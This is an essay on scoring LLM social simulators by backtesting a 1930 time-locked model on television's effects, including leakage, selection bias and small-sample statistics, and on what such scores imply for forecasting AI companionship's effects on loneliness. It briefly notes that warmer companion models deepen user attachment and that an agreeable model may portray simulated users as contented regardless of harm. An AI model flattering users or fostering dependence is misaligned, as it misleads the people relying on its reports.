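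The length of exposure matters as much as the limit. An effect of +0.02 per year counts as "no effect", but over five preschool years it adds up to +0.10, which would count as a benefit under the same limit. In this test, the simulated children have television for all five years, and the researcher divides the difference by five to get the effect per year.

For voting, a limit of one percentage point makes more sense than 0.05 standard deviations. Television lowered turnout in non-presidential elections by about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 2 points in ten years. One standard deviation is about 50 points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, so this fall is only 0.04 standard deviations and would count as no effect, even though two adults in every hundred stopped voting.

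| Outcome | Exposure | "No material effect" | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' test scores | One more preschool year | Within 0.05 standard deviations | No material effect |
| Turnout in non-presidential elections | Ten years | Within 1 percentage point | Fall |
| Club and community life | Two years | Within 5% | Fall |

Calling lower turnout or fewer club meetings a harm is a value judgement. The researcher should write it down with the limits before running anything.

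### Running the households

The researcher describes 1,000 households in the proportions of the 1930 census, because talkie produces too many London physicians when the household isn't specified. The researcher then runs each household through two branches, one in which the family and most of its neighbours buy a television in 1931 and one in which there is no television.

Talkie would probably become incoherent in a long simulated conversation. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either talkie or a modern model, to test whether talkie changed their view of the morals of the past. They used short prediction tasks, partly because talkie is worse than the modern model at staying coherent. A simulation could also use short tasks. It would advance a year at a time, and at each step talkie's base version would complete a short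 letter from the mother to her sister. Each prompt would include a few facts from the previous letter.

Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's chat version struggles even to fill gaps in a passage when it writes its own answers. The questionnaire should therefore consist of unfinished sentences, each with a fixed set of endings whose probabilities the researcher can compare. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) describes using a similar approach with its three smallest models, which were poor at stating percentages. If talkie gives "voted" a probability of 0.46 for a woman without television and 0.44 for the same woman with it, the simulated effect of television on her probability of voting is −2 percentage points.

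The school question must ask for an absolute measure, such as the child's reading grade level. Class rank would not show the effect, because the classmates have television too.

Because small changes in a prompt can change the answers, the researcher repeats the whole simulation 100 times with different wordings, layouts and random seeds. With two branches and fifteen simulated years, this produces three million letters.

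### From simulated lives to a score

Each run gives an average effect for each outcome, and the shares of runs showing harm, no effect and benefit can serve as a forecast. Suppose test scores fall by more than 0.05 standard deviations in 60 of the 100 runs, change by no more than 0.05 in 30 and rise by more than 0.05 in 10. The forecast would be 60% harm, 30% no effect and 10% benefit.

With three categories, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so it runs from 0 to 2. No material effect occurred, which gives

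(0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86.

The simulator did worse than somebody who knew nothing and gave each category a probability of one third, which would score (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67.

Simulators tend to exaggerate, so the researcher might halve every simulated effect before sorting the runs. Many runs that had counted as harm would then fall inside the limit and count as no effect. If the forecast became 25% harm, 70% no effect and 5% benefit, the score would drop to about 0.16. A correction that can change the score this much is legitimate only if the researcher chooses it beforehand using other data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* follows this rule, rescaling its small models' answers with constants estimated outside the test.

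Repeating the simulation does not correct an error that every run shares. If talkie's training text strongly biased its predictions about television's effects, all 100 runs might end in the same wrong category. The forecast would then give that category a probability of 100% and score 2, the worst possible.

The next table adds invented forecasts for the other outcomes. For turnout, the simulator forecasts a 20% chance of a fall, 30% of no effect and 50% of a rise. For club life, it forecasts a 70% chance of a fall, 20% of no effect and 10% of a rise. The plain forecaster is talkie's base version without any simulated people. It compares the probabilities of sentences such as "families with a television go to fewer meetings" and the same sentence with "more" instead of "fewer".

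| Forecaster | Test scores | Turnout | Club life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (invented) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Plain forecaster (invented) | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always "no effect" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

The simulator's average score is almost the same as that of someone who knows nothing, although its forecast for club life was good. The plain forecaster scores better, so in this invented case the three million letters made the forecasts worse.

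The three-way Brier score ignores the order of the categories. Turnout fell, so expecting no change was a smaller mistake than expecting a rise. But if the simulator had given 50% to no change and 30% to a rise, its score would still have been 0.98. The ranked probability score accounts for order by adding up the probabilities from fall to no change to rise and comparing the running totals with those of a perfect forecast. The simulator's first two totals are 0.2 and 0.5, and a perfect forecast's are both 1, so the simulator scores 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. With the two percentages swapped, it would score 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73.

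All of these scores also leave out the size of the effect. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes validation work that measures agreement on direction separately from accuracy on magnitude, and a backtest should do the same. A simulator that predicts a 2-point fall in turnout deserves more credit than one that predicts a 30-point fall.

The answer key's +0.02 for test scores is an estimate. If its error follows a bell curve, there is about a 12% chance that the true effect exceeds 0.05 and counts as a benefit. The simulator's forecast would then score 1.26 instead of 0.86, so its expected score is 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 1.26 = 0.91. Errors in the key also make different simulators appear to share a mistake, because the researcher scores them all against the same key.

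### Forecasts people made at the time

Always answering "no effect" takes little effort, but it can be a reasonable strategy. Kraft's *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* found that 36% of the effects in randomized education trials were below 0.05 standard deviations. The strategy's score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses. It averages 1.33 here, but if the researcher added nine outcomes that television didn't affect, the average would fall to 0.33 and easily beat equal thirds. The researcher should therefore publish the score for each outcome.

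Forecasts by people who lived at the time are a more interesting comparison. In *The Outlook for Television*, Dunlap (1932) asked eight prominent men to look ten to twenty years ahead. George Cutten, the president of Colgate University, thought everybody might get a college education at home. Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, then governor general of the Philippines, expected voters to take a "lively interest" in policy and think more for themselves. James Freeman, the bishop of Washington, rejected the fear that people would stop gathering for worship.

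Cutten, Roosevelt and Freeman gave no probabilities, so someone would have to assign them. Suppose the outcome each statement implies gets 70% and the other two get 15% each. Cutten's statement implies better scores, Roosevelt's higher turnout and Freeman's no loss of community life. All three are wrong, and each scores 0.7² + 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 1.24. This is a little harsh, since Cutten was not thinking of toddlers and Roosevelt did not mention turnout.

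A later forecast, the American Historical Association's *What Is the Future of Television?* (1945), does far better. This pamphlet for soldiers doubted that television would educate people much, because over 70% of evening radio programmes were already plain entertainment. It also quoted a former radio commissioner who expected family cars to stand idle while everybody watched at home. If these views count as a 70% probability of no effect on scores and a 70% probability of a fall in club life, each gets a score of 0.14. The pamphlet took no clear view on politics, so each of the three outcomes for that question gets a probability of one third. Its average score is 0.31.

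People who have not seen the answer key should code the forecasts, because a coder who knows what happened will be tempted to count a forecast of idle cars as a forecast of empty meeting halls. They also need a rule for choosing forecasts, such as taking every forecast in one book or one year of a magazine. American Heritage's *Where the Media Critics Went Wrong* collects writers from around 1950 who expected the mass media to make Americans passive and obedient. The author chose these writers because the 1960s seemed to prove them wrong, so they are a poor sample of what people believed.

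*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broad set of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself, and experts did hardly better than anyone else, so a simulator could beat this record without being very good.

Talkie's training data may also include some of these forecasts. In an article published eighteen years before the cutoff, Gilfillan promised "enormous educational value" and said the home theater would help preserve the home. If talkie produces the same predictions, it may be repeating his. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem about modern models, whose training data often includes the human forecasts that researchers later compare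 them with. Dunlap's book is a safer comparison because it came out after talkie's cutoff.

### How the question gives away the answer

A model that has read nothing about television's effects can still learn about them from the researcher. Paleka and colleagues explain the simplest case with a time traveller from 2035, who asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040 and plans to mark your answer at once. You can deduce that the answer is yes, because the traveller could not yet know that it was no.

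Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. A forecaster who knew when the test took place could answer those questions without foresight.

Selection is a bigger worry for television, because it can affect scores even if the model does not detect the test. Some researchers write forecasting questions from old news reports, which cover things that happened. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without giving it any information about the events. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting websites, where people write the questions beforehand, the same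 method scored only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The outcomes in a television backtest, like questions drawn from news reports, tend to be chosen because something changed. Turnout is on the list because Gentzkow suspected an effect and found one, and club life is on it because attendance at meetings fell in a Canadian town after television arrived. A simulator that always predicts that a new technology will change every outcome would look accurate on such a list.

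People in 1950 would have written a very different list of questions. Time's *Radio* reports a university president's warning of a "nation of morons", along with a school principal's survey reporting that television had brought closer families, fewer street accidents and less idle conversation. New York's fire department complained that aerials knocked off firemen's hats. In 1955 a Senate committee asked about juvenile delinquency, and the psychologist Maccoby (1955) and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had to explain how little could be learned from the research. None of these people asked about turnout in midterm elections.

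Descriptions leak in the same way. A simulator might predict the fall in turnout if its prompt mentions that the evening news lasts fifteen minutes, a detail a researcher would include only after learning that it mattered. One way to check is to run the simulation with and without that detail. If the forecast probability of a fall rises from 20% to 45% (invented figures) when the prompt mentions the short newscast, much of the forecast came from the researcher's hindsight.

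Even telling the model that most families bought a set gives it information that a forecaster in 1930 did not have. In Radio Broadcast (1928), the inventor Lee De Forest thought affordable home television was "very likely" more than twenty-five years away. Four years later, in Dunlap's book, he expected it within ten years in most well-to-do homes in the populous parts of America. The scores in this test therefore apply only to forecasts of what television would do if it spread.

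A prompt needs period newspapers to keep talkie in the right year, but searching for them can let in hindsight. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently because the search engine's rankings reflected later events. A researcher who searches an archive for articles on "radio and family life" may likewise get the ones that now look prophetic, so it would be safer to draw articles at random from a given week.

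### Blind questions, failed inventions and a modern twin

The best protection is to separate the people who write the questions from the people who know the results. One team would compile the answer key without seeing the prompts. Another would write a standard list of outcomes, such as sleep, school marks, voting, worship, arrests and visits to neighbours, before learning which technology the test was about. The same list would apply to television, video games and social media.

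The researcher would have to drop the many outcomes on that list that have no good measurement. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the researcher could have verified every possible answer. Test scores meet this rule because Gentzkow and Shapiro's study was precise enough to detect a sizeable harm or benefit, and it showed that neither was likely. The Canadian study covered only one town, so it fails the rule because it could hardly have shown that nothing changed. Club life should therefore probably be dropped from the illustration, which would remove the simulator's best score.

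The backtest should include some technologies that failed. Ogburn's 1937 government report is a useful source because it lists promising inventions chosen before anyone knew which would succeed. According to Old Magazine Articles, they included prefabricated houses, automobile trailers and facsimile transmission as well as television. Ogburn (1947), in *How Technology Changes Society*, was still unsure whether people would buy a machine that printed a newspaper at home by radio. Ordinary newspapers were cheap, many farms had no electricity, and radio already carried the news. Home facsimile never caught on. If simulated families adopt it as eagerly as they adopt television, the simulator is not modelling what people want.

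Invented technologies can show whether a simulator tends to predict harm regardless of the technology. The researcher might describe a cabinet that fills the sitting room with scents sent by wireless. There is no measured effect to compare with the prediction, but there is little reason to think the cabinet would lower a child's test scores by much. If the simulator estimates a 55% chance of harm from the scent cabinet, its 60% estimate for television provides almost no evidence about television's effects.

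Talkie's modern twin can help measure the gain from hindsight, because it was trained on web text that discusses television's effects. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines this gain as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error a model would make without hindsight. The difference between the twin's score and talkie's is a first estimate of that amount.

The difference between the two scores is only a first estimate of the value of hindsight, because the twin also learned from cleaner and more varied text. Yakura and colleagues point out that every available model differs from a time-locked one in more than its cutoff. Asking both models about the telephone partly corrects for this, since both were trained on text about its early effects. If, to use invented numbers again, the twin's score is better than talkie's by 0.30 on television and by 0.10 on the telephone,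 then hindsight about television accounts for about 0.20. The true gain may be larger, since the twin's training text also includes later research on the telephone.

If the twin also does badly on television despite having read about the results, the method or the model is too weak for the test. Talkie's failure would then show very little about whether anyone could have foreseen television's effects.

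### Three technologies are close to three observations

A researcher who scored ten outcomes for each of the three technologies would have thirty results, but not thirty independent tests. Many of television's effects depend on people spending their evenings at home watching light entertainment. Depending on whether a simulator predicts that change, it will tend to get turnout, club life and newspaper reading all right or all wrong.

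If the simulator's errors on any two outcomes have a correlation of r, then n outcomes carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten outcomes are worth 1.8. With r = 0.8, they are worth 1.2, and all thirty are worth fewer than four. Nobody has measured r for television, but it is probably high.

Paleka and colleagues show how such correlations can also reward overconfidence. In their example, a hidden coin flip decides whether a whole series of flips favours heads or tails by two to one. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each flip. A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance does worse on average, but beats the honest forecaster whenever the series favours heads, which is half the time. Similarly, if several simulators are tested on television alone, the top scorer may be the one that made the boldest guess about how families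 would spend their evenings and happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that the result doesn't depend on a single guess.

Counting each technology once, as a success or a failure, is therefore safer. If the researcher sets the pass mark so that a simulator with no skill would pass each test half the time, such a simulator would pass all three with a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight. Most scientists would not accept three passes as strong evidence of skill.

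Three passes also don't rule out a high failure rate. If the simulator fails a fraction f of such tests, it passes three in a row with probability (1 − f)³. That probability falls to 5% when f is 0.63, so at the usual 95% confidence level the simulator could still fail 63% of such tests.

The result can also be used to compare two hypotheses about the simulator. One that is right 80% of the time passes all three tests with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and one that guesses at random passes with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Passing all three is therefore about four times as likely if the simulator is the reliable kind. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of being reliable before the tests should now give it about 50%.

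A single failure removes nearly all of this evidence. The reliable simulator would pass exactly two of three tests with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, and the coin-flipper would do so with probability 0.375, so the result barely distinguishes them. Even the reliable simulator has a 49% chance of failing at least one test.

### Adding radio, cinema and the telephone

More technologies would help. Radio, cinema, the telephone and mobile phones would bring the total to seven.

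| Result | Chance of doing this well by coin-flipping | Failure rate could still be | Odds for an 80% simulator over a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 8 | 63% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 2 | 86% | 1 to 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 128 | 35% | 27 to 1 |
| 6 of 7 | 1 in 16 | 52% | 7 to 1 |

Seven passes would be respectable evidence, and six would still be useful. But to bring the highest plausible failure rate below 10%, a simulator would need 29 passes in a row. There may not be 29 technologies that changed daily life this much and were measured well.

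Suitable models exist for some of the additions. Luo and colleagues list TimeCapsuleLLM, which has a cutoff of 1875, the year before Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent. GPT-1900 has a cutoff before the spread of cinemas, and TypewriterLM has one before regular radio broadcasting. The yearly ChronoGPT models begin in 1999, when many Americans already had mobile phones, so smartphones would be a better choice.

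TimeCapsuleLLM has 1.2 billion parameters and GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion, compared with talkie's 13 billion. If the two smaller models fail, the most likely reason is that they are too small. Because the seven tests would use several different models, they would measure the reliability of the general method more than that of any one simulator.

The answer keys are a harder problem, because few people in 1880 measured anything that would reveal the telephone's effect on friendship. Pool's book supplies forecasts to compare with a model's, and an ibiblio post recommending it mentions a similar database of early predictions about the internet, compiled by Elon University and the Pew Research Center. But forecasts don't show what effects a technology actually had, and an old technology with a weak answer key counts as less than a full observation.

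Radio is probably the best addition because it raised voter turnout, while television lowered it. A simulator would fail one of the two tests if it predicted that every new device keeps people from voting, or that broadcasting always makes people better citizens. To pass both, it would have to predict how people fitted each device into their evenings.

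## What a good score would and would not say about AI companionship

Suppose a simulator passes the test on television, social media and a few older technologies. Researchers then apply the same procedure to AI companionship, using a current model, and it forecasts that twenty years with a companion will make people somewhat lonelier. The earlier score supports this forecast only if companions resemble older media in the ways that matter, and direct evidence about companions is still limited.

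### What researchers have measured so far

In the shortest experiments, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had each person spend 15 minutes talking to a companion, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness, on a scale up to 100, fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. It rose among those who did nothing. In a second experiment, which 922 people finished, one group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and their loneliness fell consistently. But the researchers measured it just before and just after each conversation, so most of this evidence concerns relief on the same day.

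Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal workings, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or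 social health. People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a team from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice users ended the month slightly less lonely than text users, but the advantage disappeared among heavy users. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for how they started. But people chose how long to use it, so something else in their lives could explain both the longer use and the worse outcomes. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot,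 so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one.

An AI companion may also be a poor substitute for a person. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with an AI reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

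The longest study here, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those most involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think the chatbots displaced human company. They may be right, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. People with few friends may instead use chatbots more. Another weakness is that the study lost 63% of its original sample, although most of those people had left the recruitment website.

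In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that people who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they could not determine whether loneliness had led people to AI or using AI had made them lonelier. Experiences varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

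| Study | Length | Time with the AI in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | About 1¾ hours | Less lonely after talking |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | At least 3½ hours | No overall difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | About 2 to 3½ hours | No discernible benefit; more attachment to warmer versions |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | About 2½ hours on average | Heavier users lonelier; no group without a chatbot |
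| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Users decided | Heavier users had lower wellbeing; not a trial |

A typical participant in the trials spent two or three hours with the AI over the whole experiment, less time than an American family in 1950 spent watching television in a day. Even the year-long study covers only one of the twenty years in question.

### From a good score to a forecast

With so little direct evidence, a simulator's record on older technologies could be valuable. The argument for relying on it has four premises:

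1. The simulator retrodicted the effects of past technologies without leakage.
2. It succeeded because it captures, in a general way, how people change.
3. The modern model that makes the new forecast captures this too.
4. AI companionship is similar enough to past media for the same understanding to apply.

If one of them is false, the forecast may still be right, but the good score is no longer much reason to believe it.

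### Whether the simulator predicted anything

Researchers can do more to secure the first premise than the others. They can use a time-locked model, search its training text for material from after the cutoff date, and have people who don't know the results write the questions.

The people who build the simulator know what television did. They choose how the simulator stores memories, how far it advances at each step and how it turns answers into numbers. They will probably look for a fault if their first version predicts that television will raise voter turnout, but they may not if it predicts a fall. After enough rounds of this, the simulator will match the known outcomes even though the model was given no later text.

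In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) describe how modellers commonly tune a groundwater model on half of the data and "verify" it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half badly, so they adjust it again, which turns the supposed test into more tuning. A simulator's builders could avoid this by making all their adjustments on one technology, such as radio, then running the finished program once on television and publishing the result, good or bad.

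### Right for the wrong reason

The second premise is harder to establish because a simulator can produce a correct answer for the wrong reasons. Oreskes and colleagues point out that different models can produce the same output, and that two errors can cancel each other out unnoticed.

Suppose television reduced turnout by 0.2 percentage points a year because people watched for four hours a day and each daily hour lowered turnout by 0.05 points. A simulator based on two hours a day and 0.10 points per hour would still predict television's effect exactly. But if people then spent an hour a day with an AI companion, and that hour affected turnout as much as an hour of television did, the simulator would predict twice the true effect.

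Oreskes and colleagues therefore object to the words people use for such tests. Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which they consider impossible if the model is of an open system, meaning one that factors outside the model can affect. Calling a model valid means only that it has no known flaws or contradictions. Agreement with observations can only confirm a model, and only to a degree. They doubt that models in artificial intelligence are any different.

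Still, confirmation can be strong, and it grows with the number and variety of observations a model matches. If a simulator predicted only harm, its predictions could simply reflect the complaints of the time. A simulator that predicted higher turnout after radio, lower turnout after television and hardly any change in test scores would be much harder to dismiss. Researchers can also check the intermediate steps. The survey of two Canadian towns recorded what children gave up for television, so a simulator that got those changes roughly right would be less likely to have succeeded because its errors cancelled out.

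### The climate precedent

The third premise has a problem, because researchers test one model and use a different one to make the forecast. Climate scientists have the same problem, since they replace their models long before anyone can check a fifty-year projection, and they have a fairly good answer to it.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) compared 17 old projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures observed after publication. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Nearly all of the models are obsolete, but only old models have been around long enough to be proved right or wrong. RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, concluded that their success should increase confidence in current models. A simulator's defenders could similarly argue that if even a small model time-locked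 to 1930 correctly predicted television's effects, a much larger one with the same basic design should do better.

The comparison with climate models makes the simulator look better than it should, though. Old and new climate models rest on the same physics, so when an old one succeeds, researchers can tell which equations were responsible. Talkie and a modern language model learn to predict text in the same way but from different text, and companies then train the modern one further to be helpful and agreeable. Nobody can identify the part of talkie that represents how families behave and locate the same part in a current model.

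The climate projections were also made before the outcomes they predicted. Hausfather and colleagues distinguish them from "hindcasts", in which modellers run a model over decades that have already passed. They warn that hindcasts are not always independent of the model's tuning, and this warning applies to a television backtest because it is a hindcast.

Even climate scientists disagree about the value of a good fit. Knutti (2017), setting out the arguments against giving better-performing models more weight, notes that researchers have no agreed way to turn performance on past data into a measure of skill at projecting the future. *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* similarly says that measures of fit give little information about whether a model is adequate for projections.

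A modern language model has one large advantage over talkie, the old model. Its training data covers television, video games and social media, so it can reason from that record when predicting the effects of AI companions. A backtest may therefore underestimate what a modern model can do. But talkie could reason from the telephone, cinema and early radio, so a television backtest tests the same ability on a smaller scale. It also tests whether a model can tell when a precedent is misleading, as radio was for television's effect on turnout.

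The modern model's training data also includes a lot of writing about AI companions, such as advertisements, science fiction and alarmed newspaper columns. Its forecast may reflect the tone of that writing. The companies that sell chatbots also decide how their models talk about AI, which could bias a forecast of AI's effects.

Researchers could test the third premise by testing each generation of models on a technology it has not seen. They could use a model with a 1930 cutoff for television, one with a 2003 cutoff for social media, and a current model for companion trials that finish after its cutoff. If accuracy stays the same or improves from one generation to the next, that would be some evidence that skill carries over.

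### How far companions resemble older media

Like television, an AI companion takes up time, often time at home that people might have spent with each other. Robert Kraut, who led the 1990s study of Pittsburgh families going online, is one of Zhang's coauthors, and their paper tests the same idea about companions that he tested about the internet. If most of the effect of companions comes from displaced time, the older technologies are good guides to it.

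An AI companion responds to its user, whereas television showed the same thing to everyone watching. A companion may remember that a user's sister is ill, and it can suggest calling her or keep the user talking until midnight. People can also come to use a chatbot for companionship without having sought it. In the Character.AI survey, people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later. On social media, people are usually reading what someone else wrote, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a companion occupies a person's social attention with nobody at the other end, so that person's friends lose company too.

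Companions also change with each release. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship. The average rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. This behaviour affects users, though moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest ones. Forecasting twenty years of AI companionship therefore partly means forecasting what companies will decide to sell.

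A climate projection can fail because the model represents the climate wrongly or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors by comparing how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences. This raised the number of projections that matched the observations from ten to 14 of the 17. A simulator's users could similarly make one forecast for AI companions that encourage people to see their friends and another for companions designed to maximise time spent talking. Later researchers would score the forecast whose assumption was closer to the truth.

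The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that no amount of past data covers a new situation. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) calls the warming climate a "never before experienced state" and argues that even a system known to be reliable for the twentieth century could not be shown to be reliable for the twenty-first. The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC (2007), likewise says that researchers cannot directly check whether a given test is a good guide to projections, because no observed period is exactly like the one being projected.

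This objection seems too strong here, since taken strictly it would rule out forecasts about anything new. Television was also new in 1930. If a model correctly predicted television's effects using only information about radio and cinema, that would be at least relevant to whether it can predict the effects of another new technology.

The choice of technologies causes a subtler bias. Television, video games and social media all spread widely, which they probably would not have done if they had caused obvious and severe harm to most of their users. Most of their well-measured average effects are small, so a simulator that predicted mild effects for everything would score well, but it would miss an AI companion that did grave harm to a small minority. Such harm is plausible, since Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits after the deaths of young users. Still, a third of the young people in Gallup's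 survey had already used AI as a companion, and other widely used technologies are a fair comparison if the question is what a widely used technology does.

Rough numbers show how much a good score might be worth. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 90% chance, and then, each time assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the second 50%, the third 70% and the fourth 50%. The chance that all four hold is

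0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16.

Suppose also that the forecast chooses between harm, no material effect and benefit, and is right 80% of the time if the premises hold and a third of the time otherwise. Its chance of being right is 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.33 ≈ 0.41, which is only slightly better than a guess. An optimist who gives each premise a 90% chance gets 0.64. Most of the disagreement will be over the second and fourth premises. More backtests can help with the second but do little about the fourth.

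### What a failure would mean

A poor score is not clear evidence against simulation either. Oreskes and colleagues explain that when a prediction fails, the fault may be in the main idea or in any of the other assumptions needed to test it, and there is often no simple way to tell which.

Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, describes how astronomers tested Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift position between winter and summer. Astronomers looked for the shift, found none, and many of them rejected the theory. The theory was right about the earth's motion, but the test also assumed that the stars were fairly close and that the available instruments were good enough to detect the shift, and both assumptions were wrong.

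Talkie could be a similarly inadequate instrument, too weak to show what a stronger model with the same cutoff could do. The description of television may have been confusing, or the answer key may be wrong. Suppose that with a model as weak as talkie, a sound method would pass the test 30% of the time and a worthless one 20% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand would, after a failure, still give the sound method a chance of

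0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 47%.

Stainforth and colleagues consider failure more useful than success when testing climate models, because failure to reproduce the past reveals a fault that developers can work on, while success justifies only limited confidence. Failure is less useful for testing simulators, because the model that fails is much weaker than the one people would use for the forecast. It would become informative if it persisted as time-locked models improved, or if a model failed to predict television's effects after predicting simpler social effects from its own period.

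### Whether people would want the change

All of this concerns what happens to people. Even a perfect score would not show whether they would want it to happen.

De Freitas and colleagues use a standard definition of loneliness, in which it comes from a gap between the social connection people want and the connection they have. The gap can shrink because people get more connection or because they want less. Imagine a woman who would like company six evenings a week and has it on three. After ten years with an AI companion, she wants company on two evenings and has it on one. The gap has shrunk from three evenings to one, so she may well score as less lonely on a questionnaire, though her earlier self might be horrified by the change. This outcome is not inevitable, since people who talked to the chatbot in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano reported a growing desire to connect with others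 over the first two weeks. To show which change occurred, a simulator should report how much company people want and how much they have, as well as how lonely they feel.

The answer also depends on when people are asked. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, people predicted that their loneliness after talking to a chatbot would average 43.6 on a 100-point scale, but it averaged 34.5, so they had underestimated the benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, their attachment grew and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which is weak evidence that they approve of it, given that the warm versions' appeal was fading. The researchers conclude that people's early preferences overstate how much they will approve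 of such behaviour later.

History provides no correct answers against which to test a simulator's predictions about endorsement. Researchers could find out whether viewers in 1960 were glad to own a television, and a simulator could try to predict their answers, but television had already changed those viewers, so their answers are another of its effects. Heavy use is not a better measure of endorsement, since some students use Instagram but would pay to have it removed for everyone.

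A simulation could still help people decide whether to use an AI companion. Researchers could show prospective users and people who have used companions for years the same detailed accounts of two possible lives, one with a companion and one without, and ask which they would choose and why. If both groups prefer the same life for similar reasons, that is better evidence in its favor than the approval of either group alone. If they disagree, no forecast can show which group is right. Researchers would also need to check the accounts carefully, since a model trained to be agreeable may portray users as contented regardless of how the companion affected them.

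### Forecasts made now and scored later

The missing evidence about AI companions will arrive gradually. While a new trial is still running, a research team could simulate it and publish the forecast before anyone sees the results. This would test a modern model on AI companions themselves, with no risk that the results had leaked into its training data.

A new trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues would test the simulator on more than one average. The simulator would have to predict how quickly the appeal of a warm companion fades, and whether the warmest version or a more moderate one produces the most attachment. A simulator that exaggerates might predict the most attachment to the warmest version. The researchers should include the same kinds of comparison forecasts as in the television test.

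Oreskes recommends that scientists use short-range output to evaluate a model and long-range output to explore what might happen under different choices, and that they avoid definite predictions about the distant future. She says successful prediction usually comes from learning from earlier mistakes. Weather forecasters can do this because, as Stainforth and colleagues note, they have a large archive of past forecasts and outcomes.

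However, short forecasts test only fast processes. Facebook's harm may have built up over years, while the Pittsburgh families' early troubles mostly faded. A simulator could predict every four-week trial correctly and still miss a slow loss of interest in other people. Backtests cover decades, but they test a different model on a different technology.

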